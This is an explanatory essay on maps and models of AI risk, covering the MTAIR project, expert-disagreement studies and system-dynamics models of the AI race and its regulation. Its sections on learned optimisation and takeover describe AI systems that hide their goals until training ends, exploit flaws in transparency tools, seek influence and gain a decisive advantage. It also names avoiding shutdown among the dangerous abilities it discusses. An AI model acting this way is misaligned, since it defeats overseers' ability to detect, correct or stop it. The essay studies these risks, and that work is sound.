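MTAIR's map uses the same arrow for causes and for evidence. In the analogies module, an arrow leads from facts about how humans evolved to the difficulty of building HLMI. Those facts may affect a person's estimate of the difficulty, but human evolution isn't causing progress in AI laboratories. A reader can look for a box to block on a fault tree, but blocking one on MTAIR's map may achieve nothing, because the box may only be evidence. A policymaker therefore needs the accompanying text to find out which boxes are worth acting on.

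The graph is also acyclic, so it cannot show later events affecting the race that helped cause them. Analytica sometimes draws a two-headed arrow between modules, but only because one module contains an "alias", a copy of a node that belongs to the other. The arrow does not indicate a loop.

### The plan for asking experts

The MTAIR team wanted to know whether experts used terms in the same way before asking them for probabilities. Survey answers about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive can't be compared if respondents define it differently or reject the concept. Surveying people about mesa-optimisers is harder, because few people outside the group already worried about them know the term well enough to answer, so the sample would lean towards that group.

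The team chose pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An interviewer gives an expert cards with terms from AI safety and asks the expert to group them in any way that seems useful. The expert talks through the choices, adds missing terms and copies any card that belongs in more than one group. The interviewer asks what connects the cards in a pile and whether colleagues would agree. Comparing the piles might show, for instance, that one expert treats deception as a kind of software fault and another treats it as a sign that an AI has goals. Experts can also object to the structure of the map, which they couldn't do in a questionnaire built on that structure.

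Choosing the experts was also difficult. AI safety researchers are probably the right people to ask about the field's own definitions, but questions about learning or evolution may call for machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or biologists. The best people in each field tend to have the least time. Someone who is good at thinking up a mechanism also may not be good at judging how likely it is. The team thought generalist forecasters might be better at judging likelihood and hoped to combine them with the experts.

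The model would also include "meta-uncertainties", reasons for doubt that don't belong to any particular box. These include the poor record of long-term forecasting, biases in the experts' answers, the choice of historical comparisons, mistakes in the map's structure and possibilities nobody has thought of. Few other risk models account for the chance that the whole diagram is wrong. But the team said only that these doubts would lower confidence in the model's conclusions. If long-term forecasts are unreliable, a 10 per cent estimate might need a wider range around it, or it might need to move towards another figure, and the plan gave no rule for choosing.

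Much of this remained a plan. When the team described pile sorting in its posts, it had tried the method only on its own members and had no good way to summarise the results except in long written discussion. By June 2022 the project had a detailed qualitative map and, according to the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, an initial software version that could accept probabilities. The team later produced a worked example based on Carlsmith's argument, and Meyer took up the idea of automating the work. There appear to be no published results from sorting sessions with outside experts, and no set of expert probabilities for the whole map.

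### Have these maps improved the debate?

There is some evidence that people read the 2019 diagram. The post lists more than 30 links to it from elsewhere, including a few duplicates, mostly from 2019 and 2020. At least one reader used the diagram, first as a checklist for analysing technology companies and then as the basis for a network with numbers. While rebuilding it, this reader noticed missing arrows. For example, better AI services ought to make it easier to correct mistakes along the way, but no arrow connected the two. Two years of reading the map had apparently not exposed this gap, so its discovery during redrawing is slight evidence that drawing such maps is useful.

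The diagram's clearest effect was that it led to MTAIR, and MTAIR's own influence is hard to find. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reviewed research on catastrophic AI risk and wrote that it still mostly handles disputes about the structure of scenarios through narrative discussion or by exploring several scenarios. MTAIR set out to fill that gap, but their summary of the research does not mention it.

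The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* comes closest to testing whether finding cruxes changes minds, though it did not use a diagram. In 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly worked together for eight weeks. Eleven were "concerned" specialists, and 11 were "sceptics", most of them superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Their task was to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

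The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but often for reasons unrelated to the exercise. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that politicians and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

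The trouble was that the two groups had different cruxes, not simply that they misunderstood one another, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about whether alignment research would succeed, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The imaginary researchers with estimates of 30 and 3 per cent could settle their dispute with one question because they agreed on everything else. Real disputants rarely agree on that much, so a map may need to mark which group each box is a crux for.

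The study also shows that the 2019 map left out much of the wider dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute identified four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Cottier and Shah's questions cover dangerous goals well but barely touch the other three. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 per cent, so long arguments over whether it will ever arrive would not have addressed their disagreement. The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, which make up most of a hypothesis map, so even a complete and accurate map might not persuade them.

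The study was small, and the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, which made convergence less likely. They also pointed out that if one question could settle so large a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already. But an earlier, larger tournament had a similar result. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an 80,000 Hours interview with the economist Ezra Karger, gives the average estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The two groups' estimates converged little after extensive discussion.

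People who haven't made up their minds may get more from such maps than the disputants do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) built a map for them in *Why They Disagree*, using language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identify "root" disagreements, which would remain if the others were resolved. On existential risk, claims about present facts made up about 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements. Causal claims accounted for 40 per cent of the root disagreements, forecasts for 26 per cent, and conflicts over values for 11 per cent.

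If that is right, Cottier and Shah mapped the right kind of question, since nearly all their boxes are forecasts or causal claims. Some of their 2019 questions also reappear. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, interviewed separately, disagree at root about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is close to the 2019 questions about sudden growth. They also disagree about whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure, a question missing from the 2019 list.

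The percentages depend on the language models' judgement of which disagreements are basic. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but identifying the root of a dispute is harder than summarising what someone said. Koçak and colleagues claim only that their map could help observers and policymakers, "if not the proponents themselves." Even that claim needs testing. Researchers could give one group of newcomers the written debate and another group the debate plus a map, then see which group better identifies the questions that divide the experts. There is no known trial of this kind for Cottier and Shah's diagram or MTAIR's.

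## Inside the MTAIR model: from technical assumptions to loss of control

MTAIR's map runs from very general questions about intelligence to catastrophes. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* covers the modules in order: analogies and prior beliefs, the routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the growth of its abilities, learned optimisation, safety research, and the failure modes. Earlier modules feed into later ones, so someone who changes their mind about how evolution produced the human brain may also have to change their estimate of how likely a machine takeover is.

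### Analogies and prior beliefs

The first module concerns how hard it is to make a mind slightly more intelligent once it is about as capable as a human. If small improvements are easy at that level, AI could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress could slow even with AI doing the research. Nobody can measure this difficulty yet, so the team collected indirect evidence from human evolution, the human brain, human culture, the history of AI and recent machine learning.

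Our ancestors' intelligence seems to have risen unusually fast after they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, but this evidence is hard to interpret. The improvements were probably easy to find if natural selection favoured intelligence about as strongly as before, but evolution might have been solving harder problems if that selection had suddenly become much stronger. A later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives another reason for caution, arguing that individual brains improved smoothly and that the leap came when culture let people accumulate what they had learned across generations. The author doubts that AI research has a comparable untapped resource.

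The team combines such clues with a naive Bayes classifier, a formula that treats each clue as independent of the others. The user estimates whether a claim is true and, separately, how much more likely it would be if improvements were easy. This lets a neuroscientist judge whether the brain's cortex has a uniform structure without having any view on AI. But the independence assumption can badly distort the result. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent and finds five clues, each twice as likely if improvements are easy. The classifier raises the estimate to 97 per cent, but if all five clues reflect a single fact, such as the simplicity of the brain's design, the right answer is only 67 per cent.

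Four results go forward to later modules:

- how hard improvements are at the human level;
- whether they become exponentially harder (or worse) beyond it;
- whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above ours;
- whether progress depends mainly on earlier gains in intelligence, or on something slower such as physical experiments.

The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, argues that all intelligence is specialised for particular situations. Someone who agrees would expect intelligence to have an upper limit, or deny that it can be ranked on a single scale. On either view, the rest of the map leads to a much less dramatic future.

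### Paths to HLMI

The next module estimates when HLMI will arrive and what kind of system it will be. The date depends heavily on the computing power available, which the team calculates for each year by dividing a project's likely budget by the price of computation. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021 and may follow the steep recent trend for some years. It then grows with world gross domestic product (GDP), with two exceptions. If companies race, it rises towards the share of the economy that technology firms spend on research. If a government launches a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, it rises to about 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP.

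The model includes seven routes to HLMI. The first is deep learning (training large neural networks) with ordinary improvements. The others are evolutionary algorithms, hybrids of statistical and hand-designed methods, approaches based on cognitive science, whole brain emulation, neuromorphic AI and a catch-all. A route generally succeeds once both its software and its hardware are ready, and HLMI arrives when the earliest route succeeds. The team estimates the hardware needed using five "anchors", four of them from a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. One anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another on all the computation that evolution performed between the first nervous systems and humans. The team then averages the resulting dates with cruder forecasts, such as extrapolations of past progress.

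This structure biases the dates in both directions. If the estimates for the seven routes contain independent errors, the earliest estimate is likely to be too early. Within each route, the last requirement to be ready sets the date, and the estimate for that requirement is likely to be too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected neither.

The seven routes also show how unclear it still seemed in 2021 which method would lead to HLMI. Companies have since put most of their effort into deep learning, so a user today might give that route nearly all the weight. This would change much of the map, because the kind of HLMI affects how many breakthroughs remain, how likely mesa-optimisers are and how easily one project can use another's improvements.

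### Takeoff speed and discontinuity

In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth distinguish a discontinuity from an intelligence explosion, either of which could happen without the other. A discontinuity is a very large, sudden jump in AI capabilities around the arrival of HLMI. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, through better software or hardware, that accelerates until progress is almost vertical.

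They use the distinction to summarise the views of MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, alignment researcher Paul Christiano, economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic.

| View | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | Economic growth after HLMI | Many comparable HLMIs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
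| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

A discontinuity could occur if one missing piece makes everything else work. Whole brain emulation is the clearest case, since a project that was 99 per cent finished would presumably have far less than 99 per cent of a brain's abilities. A discontinuity could also occur if only a few breakthroughs are left, so that the last one accounts for much of the remaining progress. Martin and Eth provisionally define "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller advances, and an intermediate number as three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 advances. But they don't settle on a definition of a breakthrough, so two users could agree about the technology and still choose different boxes.

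An intelligence explosion through software requires three of the earlier results to hold: improvements do not become steeply harder, there is no upper limit just above the human level, and progress depends more on intelligence than on slow physical processes. An explosion could also come through hardware, if HLMIs design better chips that let more HLMIs run and design still better ones. Martin and Eth mention a third kind, which would need both software and hardware improvements to sustain it, but they left it out of the model.

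If there is no explosion, the team assumes that the economy will switch to a new, faster rate of steady growth. The starting estimate, based only on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, is that the economy might double every few days or weeks, but two transitions are a very small sample for such an extreme estimate. Martin and Eth say that politics, regulation and rising costs in slow-moving industries could lengthen the doubling time, and that this part of the model needs more detail.

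The weakest assumption in the module is that intelligence, capability and economic usefulness rise together. Martin and Eth themselves give a possible counterexample. A language model given ten times the computing power might improve from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on some test, with no break in the trend. Yet it might also go from planning over a day to planning over a year, which would make it far more useful. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy later published a report on how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This framing is better because it needs no scale of intelligence and still makes sense if AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

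The module outputs the speed of growth and whether many projects will have comparable HLMIs. A discontinuity, high fixed costs and secrecy favour a single leader. Projects are more likely to stay level if those behind can easily imitate the leader or if AIs can trade improvements.

### Learned optimisation

HLMI may also learn the wrong goal. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021), by Ben Cottier, illustrates this with an AI that people train to find its way out of mazes. Every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit, so the AI may become very good at finding red doors. It performs perfectly until someone gives it a maze with a different exit. Cottier's module leads to an "inner alignment failure" if four conditions all hold:

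1. The HLMI contains a mesa-optimiser.
2. The mesa-optimiser's goal fits the intended one in training but not elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is serious enough that the HLMI is not corrigible.
4. Its developers fail to stop its deployment.

The likelihood of the first condition depends on the kind of HLMI, the breadth of its training and any built-in tendencies of the training method. The team covers the second only briefly because it found little debate about it, since there are many more ways to do well in training than ways to adopt exactly the intended goal.

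Most of the detail concerns deception. Cottier compares mesa-optimisers to employees on a trial period. The first works hard for the sake of the work. The second wants to do whatever the company wants, and keeps looking for better evidence of what that is. The third wants only the salary, so works hard until the job is secure and then does as little as possible. Developers could correct a system like the second employee, but would probably mistake a system like the third for one like the second.

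One argument for expecting deception is that a system with almost any goal could be deceptive, whereas training must produce a very specific goal to give a system the helpful employee's attitude. One argument against it is that a deceptive system must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training will end, and protect its goal from modification until then. Transparency research, which develops methods for examining what happens inside an AI, might expose deception, but Cottier acknowledges that a deceptive system could exploit flaws in these tools to make detection less likely.

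The probabilities in this chain depend on one another, which matters most for the decision to deploy. A system that hides its goal is both more dangerous and harder to catch, so a developer's record of catching ordinary faults would overstate its chance of catching such a system before deployment.

In 2021 there was little direct evidence about mesa-optimisers. The module relies partly on analogies with companies and human evolution, and partly on systems such as GPT-3, an early large language model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Cottier was unsure whether GPT-3 met the definition. Pan (2026) writes in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* that AI agents built on language models often pursue goals that diverge from their operators' intentions. This supports the worry behind the module more than its mechanism, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal without running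 an internal search. To represent that danger, a user would have to turn to another part of the map, the failure of safety research to make HLMI corrigible.

### Safety research

The safety module covers whether research could prevent these failures, and it includes three research agendas. The team warned that this module was less finished than the rest of the model.

Of these, the model covers iterated distillation and amplification in the most detail. Researchers would train an AI to imitate a person working with several AI assistants, then use copies of that AI as the assistants in the next round. The aim is for human judgement to keep up with increasingly capable systems. In the model, this works only if the method is ready before HLMI, can compete with less careful methods on cost and ability, and has a training objective whose best solution is an AI that at least tries to do what people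 want. The team also added a node for extra time, because a widely recognised sign that HLMI was close might bring extra money or ideas.

MIRI's agenda aimed at a deeper theoretical understanding of reliable agents. The team tried to map the dispute over the agenda's value but found that people disagreed about what the dispute was, so it drew a simple diagram instead, showing whether the research was possible, how difficult it was and whether it would be ready in time. Transparency tools could help several other agendas, so they did not fit a map that gave each agenda its own path.

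That separation now looks like one of the more dated parts of the model. Developers' safety plans may combine training methods with monitoring and access controls meant to limit harm even if the AI is misaligned. None of the three agendas works that way. Success in the module means making HLMI safe, with little room for using an unsafe system carefully.

### From misalignment to power

These modules feed into the box for misaligned HLMI, which has three necessary conditions: HLMI arises, people have failed to align it ahead of time, and they cannot correct course as they go. In principle, people could therefore also avoid the danger by agreeing never to build HLMI, but the model did not yet include that choice.

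People can correct course if HLMI is corrigible, whether by luck or because of research. If it isn't, the outcome depends on whether people notice the problem and have time to act. Deception makes problems harder to notice, and rapid progress leaves less time. Early HLMIs might also help by advancing safety research faster than they advance AI capabilities. The team thought this more likely if the HLMIs resembled humans or if the remaining safety work was easy to automate.

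Takeoff speed therefore matters much more to people who plan to fix problems as they appear than to people who expect to solve alignment beforehand. People may disagree about whether AI companies should slow down because they disagree about which plan is feasible.

Misalignment alone does not give an AI power, so the team added a module on "influence-seeking", the tendency of an AI to increase its ability to manipulate people because this would help with its other goals. As in Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing AI, a capable AI that acts like an agent might seek influence whatever it ultimately wanted. Whether HLMI will be that kind of agent was a major dispute, and the module on that question was unfinished.

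The other requirement for a sudden takeover is a decisive strategic advantage. Governments, laws, institutions and other AIs must fail to prevent it, and there are then three routes:

- The first HLMI may gain the advantage before it has any competitors.
- One HLMI may pull ahead of many others.
- Several HLMIs may form a coalition.

Faster economic growth widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals, which makes it easier for one HLMI to dominate.

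Nobody knows how large the lead must be. Hitler came to power in Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without first owning half its economy, and Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquests. Investors have taken over companies with borrowed money. A modest lead might be enough if an HLMI could do something similar; otherwise, it might need direct control of a large share of the world's resources.

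### The economic takeover calculation

The team used that second possibility to put a lower bound on the chance of a DSA. In this scenario, the leading project outgrows everyone else without manipulating or attacking anyone. The team assumed that a project producing more than half of world GDP would in effect have taken over. The project would reach that share if its lead over its rivals lasted longer than the growth took.

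Let *s* be the project's share of world GDP when it reaches HLMI, and *d* the time its output takes to double. If the rest of the economy stood still, the time needed would be

*t* = *d* × log₂((1 − *s*) / *s*).

A project with 0.1 per cent of world GDP, or $100 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy, would need about ten doublings to match the rest of the economy, which is 999 times its size. In the table below, the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. The starting shares are invented. The doubling times roughly follow the views above, with weekly and monthly doublings for Hanson, yearly doublings for Christiano's intermediate stage and five-year doublings for the sceptic.

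| Project's output doubles every | Lead needed from 0.1% of world GDP | Lead needed from 1% of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Month | 10 months | 7 months |
| Year | 10 years | 7 years |
| Five years | 63 years | 42 years |

A project with a one-year lead would succeed if it doubled every month and fail if it doubled every year. It might lose part of that lead during the takeoff as rivals copied its methods. If only six months of the lead remained, even doubling every month would be too slow from either starting point. The project's initial size matters much less than its growth rate, since starting ten times larger saves only about three doublings.

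The calculation is useful because it turns a vague dispute about dominance into one about growth rates and lead times, but it is not a strict lower bound. It assumes that the project never runs short of energy, factories or customers, and that the benefits stay inside the project, though a company that sold HLMI services would make its customers grow faster too. Half of world GDP also might not be enough to overcome opposition if the other half included states with nuclear weapons.

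### Four end states

The model ends at four points of no return because the team thought a catastrophe could unfold in too many ways to draw.

| End state | DSA? | Technical misalignment? | Other prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | Yes | Not always; people may misuse an aligned HLMI | The leading project chooses to pursue dominance, and its aims would cause an existential catastrophe |
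| Slow-rolling catastrophe | No | Yes | HLMIs pursue poor substitutes for what people want; society probably depends on them |
| Correlated automation failure | No | Yes | HLMIs seek influence; society probably depends on them |
| Extreme Moloch | No | No | Competition among people or groups destroys most of what they value |

The box for catastrophically misaligned HLMI covers the whole project, including the people in charge, so the HLMI itself need not be misaligned in the technical sense. For example, the box would include a small group using a perfectly obedient HLMI to take over the world for terrible ends.

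In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many HLMIs pursue goals that are close to what people want but not close enough. An economy might, for example, maximise reported customer satisfaction while customers' lives get worse. In a correlated automation failure, misaligned HLMIs seek influence and together end up taking power from humans. Both scenarios come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. Dependence on AI matters in both because people could otherwise switch the systems off, or recover after a collapse. In the model, dependence is more likely if growth is fast and incentives to remove humans from decisions are strong.

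Extreme Moloch, named after the essay *Meditations on Moloch*, requires no technical failure. For example, two blocs could each have 100 units of resources and an HLMI that does exactly what its leaders ask. If each spends 10 units on rivalry, they are evenly matched and each has 90 left for everything else. But either could dominate the other by spending more, so both keep raising their spending. When each spends 90 units, they are still evenly matched, but each has only 10 left. To avoid this, they would need an agreement that both sides could trust. Better alignment research would not help, because their HLMIs are already aligned.

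The table also shows why preventing a DSA reduces the total risk by less than it reduces the risk of a takeover. The other three end states can occur only if there is no DSA, so some worlds that avoid a takeover fail in another way. Suppose, for illustration, that HLMI is misaligned, that a DSA occurs 40 per cent of the time and is always catastrophic, and that half of the remaining worlds end in one of the other failures. The total risk is then 70 per cent. Halving the chance of a DSA reduces it only to 60 per cent.

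### The limits the team admitted

The team thought this part of the model was too binary. They thought its outcomes should lie on a continuum, and its causes should make those outcomes more likely without guaranteeing them. For example, several HLMIs take power from humans in both a takeover by a coalition of HLMIs and a correlated automation failure, and the classification depends on how closely the HLMIs cooperate.

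The model also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control. If people lost control of an electricity grid for a month and then regained it, the model would either count the loss as permanent or omit it. This could make the estimated risk too high. It could also hide the value of preparations such as manual backups, which would not prevent the loss but might make it reversible.

The model also doesn't allow for a world with some aligned HLMIs and some misaligned ones. This is a serious gap, because aligned systems might detect or restrain the others, and the result could depend on the proportion of each. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has since published a model that tracks the share of AI labour that is uncooperative. On its central path, that share reaches about 25 per cent, and small changes are enough to produce a full takeover. The figure depends on uncertain inputs,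 but a yes-or-no box for misaligned HLMI couldn't represent any share between none and all.

The team acknowledged that there was very little agreement on how to distinguish the failure modes, citing a 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. The respondents disagreed considerably about which existential risk scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. The scenarios included a war made worse by AI, which is not a separate end state in MTAIR. The map was meant to display disagreement, so the survey doesn't discredit it, but the four end states are best read as one team's way of sorting the possibilities.

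The end states have stayed more relevant than the modules that feed into them. It is still useful to ask whether AI does what its makers intend, whether one group can dominate and whether competition leaves room for restraint, whichever method produces the AI. The earlier modules depend much more on 2021 expectations about mesa-optimisers, a small set of research agendas and, above all, the arrival of HLMI as a recognisable event. Misalignment enters the model only once machines can do almost all economically relevant mental work. The model therefore wouldn't count an AI that could break into computer networks but couldn't run a business as misaligned HLMI, even if it did great damage.

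## Feedback diagrams of the AI race and of attempts to restrain it

A race to build AI could end in catastrophe even if every company made sensible decisions. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and careful testing costs 5. If both test, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 45. If only one tests, the other will finish first unless it suffers a disaster, which happens 40 per cent of the time. The company that skips testing can then expect 60, and its rival 35. If both skip testing, each can expect 42. Each company therefore does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does. But when both skip it, they end up slightly worse off than if both had tested, and the public faces a 64 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

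The figures are invented, but the set-up resembles the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careful developers pay a cost and careless ones move faster but may lose all their gains. A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn starts from a similar trade-off. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's summary, resources that a company uses to move faster cannot also be used to make its systems safer.

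Harms from such a race are what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls structural risks, meaning that nobody could have prevented them simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. In the example, a company that decided on its own to be careful would lower its expected winnings from 42 to 35, and its rival would still skip testing.

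Slowing the AI race in time might still make it end safely, but there are reasons to expect restraints to come late. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI labs that each have private evidence of danger. Each lab fears losing its position, so it waits for too high a level of risk before acting. It may also suspect that its rival is exaggerating, in which case even compelling warnings can fail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. If companies keep speeding up and restraints keep arriving late, the danger can grow even if no single decision looks like a mistake.

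### The AI Safety Camp model

In 2026 a team led by Will Petillo built a stock-and-flow model of AI development and the politics of regulating it. The team was part of AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which teams spend about three months on AI safety projects. Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe the model in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, posted that June. They used Insight Maker, a web-based simulation program, and published the model with documentation and the written stories behind it.

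The model has three nested layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market. "Perception" contains the harms AI is doing now and those it may do later. "Response" contains industry influence, activism, public concern and the resulting domestic and international regulation. Reality influences perception, which influences response, and regulation then affects reality by limiting the growth of AI capabilities.

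Within these layers, the team identifies four groups of core loops:

- *Capabilities*: each advance makes the next one easier, by giving researchers better tools and attracting investment. Left alone, this loop produces exponential growth.
- *Safety research*: better AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, so people become better at controlling AI. The systems they need to control are also becoming more powerful.
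- *Public reaction*: more capable AI increases both the risk of losing control and the costs that developers impose on everyone else. These make the public angrier, which leads to regulation that limits capabilities.
- *Politics*: activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, while vested interests obstruct it.

The team's first attempts in Insight Maker failed because the detailed subsystems they built would not fit together. The team then wrote "causal stories", plain-English accounts of the feedback loops. One sub-team searched the research literature for evidence for and against the stories, while the other turned the most important ones into mind maps on an online whiteboard. The team started writing the simulation only after it had a map it was satisfied with. When a step was hard to convert into the simulation, the team often found that an assumption was vague and went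 back to the literature.

The team included a node only if it helped to complete a loop from an important story. Each story had to concern governance that limits AI capabilities and have research behind it. The team expanded a node into a more detailed submodel only if the node mattered to the whole system, its output disagreed with known patterns in the world, and more inputs would help to correct it. These rules kept the model to a manageable size, but they also largely settled its subject before the team drew any loops.

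Every variable in the model runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means "full AGI", and the team warns that many of the model's assumptions break down there. The model therefore covers the approach to very powerful AI and cannot show whether people would lose control afterwards or could recover. The shared scale also makes different things look comparable. Nobody knows how a capability of 0.5 compares with a public grievance of 0.5, so the modeller has to choose a conversion between them.

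The team's main finding is that the path from AI progress to regulation has many steps, each of which weakens and delays the push for regulation. Suppose, for illustration, there are five: an incident makes people aware of a danger, awareness turns into grievance, grievance into political pressure, pressure into a political response, and the response into law. If each step passes on 70 per cent of the force it receives, about 17 per cent of the original force reaches the law. If each step takes three months, the law arrives after 15 months, by which time an AI capability growing by 10 per cent a month has more than quadrupled.

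The same arithmetic allows a comparison of remedies. Removing the loss from one step raises the final push to 24 per cent, while amplifying the signal by half at that step instead raises it to 36 per cent. Petillo and colleagues think such amplification, which they call "gain", matters even more than reducing losses. It could come from a public that reacts more strongly than the incident alone seems to warrant, perhaps because people rationally infer that worse is coming, or from politicians who act before voters demand it. The team also defends transparency laws that might look too mild to matter, because a government that learns of incidents sooner can respond sooner.

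*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way to skip most of the chain, without waiting for an accident or a new law. A developer would stop certain work whenever its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers, once notified, would stop related work too. But the scheme depends on companies trusting one another's test results, and the early-warning model suggests that a race destroys that trust.

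Industry influence adds a reinforcing loop to the political side. As AI develops faster, the economy comes to depend on it, and the companies gain money and reasons to lobby against a pause. If they succeed, development continues and the dependence grows. Voluntary commitments can strengthen this loop by making binding rules seem unnecessary, and so can a narrow definition of "safety" that covers only minor problems. The team thinks visible incidents and scandals can disrupt these mechanisms, so it lists transparency and speed of response among the variables with the most leverage.

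### The capacity-and-limiter model

The team also built a much smaller model, in which a capacity accelerates its own growth and a limiter restrains it. The limiter grows in proportion to the gap between the two. The team found that capacity grows exponentially if the gap turns into new limitation more slowly than the capacity accelerates, grows linearly if the two rates are equal, and levels off if the gap turns into limitation faster.

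The following equations reproduce that behaviour. They are a reconstruction and may differ from the formulas in the team's software. Let *C* be capacity and *L* the limiter:

d*C*/d*t* = *a*(*C* − *L*)

d*L*/d*t* = *b*(*C* − *L*)

Here *a* is the acceleration rate and *b* the rate at which the gap produces limitation. Capacity stops growing only when the gap closes. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at (*a* − *b*) times its current size, so it grows exponentially if *b* is smaller than *a*, stays constant if they are equal, and shrinks towards zero if *b* is larger.

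With *a* = 0.2, *C* = 1 and *L* = 0 at the start, the three cases give these values for capacity:

| Time | *b* = 0.1: *C* = 2e^(0.1*t*) − 1 | *b* = 0.2: *C* = 1 + 0.2*t* | *b* = 0.4: *C* = 2 − e^(−0.2*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

In the first case, the weakest limiter rises from 0 to about 19 by time 30, but capacity rises faster, and the gap between them grows to 20 times its initial size. Someone who counted only new laws and inspectors would see impressive progress and miss the widening gap.

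According to *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, everything other than the ratio of the two rates affects only the scale of the graph, such as the timing and the level at which capacity stops. That is true of the equations above, but the level may decide whether people survive. With *b* = 0.22, the limiter passes the test and capacity levels off at 11. If a system became uncontrollable at 5, capacity would pass that point before levelling off. Keeping capacity below 5 would require *b* to exceed 0.25.

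Late action has a similar effect. If *b* is 0.4, the strongest of the three cases, but the limiter does not start until time 10, capacity has already grown to 7.4 by then and levels off at 14.8 instead of 2. A permanent lag is worse. If the limiter always responds to the gap as it was more than about three time units earlier, capacity never levels off, but rises and falls in growing swings until the equations stop making sense. The team's simple rule about the ratio therefore holds only if the delay is short enough, and delay appears to be a main weakness of AI governance in the team's own larger model.

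### A race that nobody wins

McCreary's article *Winner Takes All?* (2026) addresses a different question, whether one AI company will pull permanently ahead of the rest, and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. The usual account has a single reinforcing loop, in which a lab's model writes better code, so its engineers build the next model faster. This loop alone would produce one winner. McCreary adds three more reinforcing loops and four balancing ones, and assesses the state of each as of May 2026.

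| Loop | How it works | McCreary's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement (reinforcing) | Better models write better code, which makes engineers more productive | Strong |
| Autonomous research (reinforcing) | Models design, run and interpret their own experiments | Emerging |
| Capital (reinforcing) | Better models attract money, which buys computing power | Strong, but uneven between companies |
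| Data (reinforcing) | Use of a model generates private data for training the next one | Strong and accelerating |
| Computing power (balancing) | Each advance needs more chips, data centres and electricity | Very strong |
| Evaluation (balancing) | More capable models are harder to test, so real progress is harder to identify | Very strong |
| Diffusion (balancing) | Rivals copy ideas and hire one another's staff | Weakening |
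| Price (balancing) | Customers choose cheaper models that are good enough | Strong |

McCreary concludes that the balancing loops are mostly holding, which fits a market where a few companies keep overtaking one another. The main threat to this balance is autonomous research. If models could carry out the whole research cycle without people, the leader might improve faster than rivals could copy it. The leader would already have used money to ease its shortage of computing power, so only the difficulty of evaluation would still slow it down, and McCreary doubts that this would be enough.

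The article lists three signs to watch for: a lab improving its training methods faster than its human researchers plausibly could, a lead in computing power that survives a market downturn, and progress on private tests that public tests no longer reflect. If two appeared together, McCreary would conclude that the reinforcing loops had become dominant. These signs make the diagram easier to test than most, but the assessments in the table rest on brief comments, and McCreary does not specify how strong a loop must be to outweigh another.

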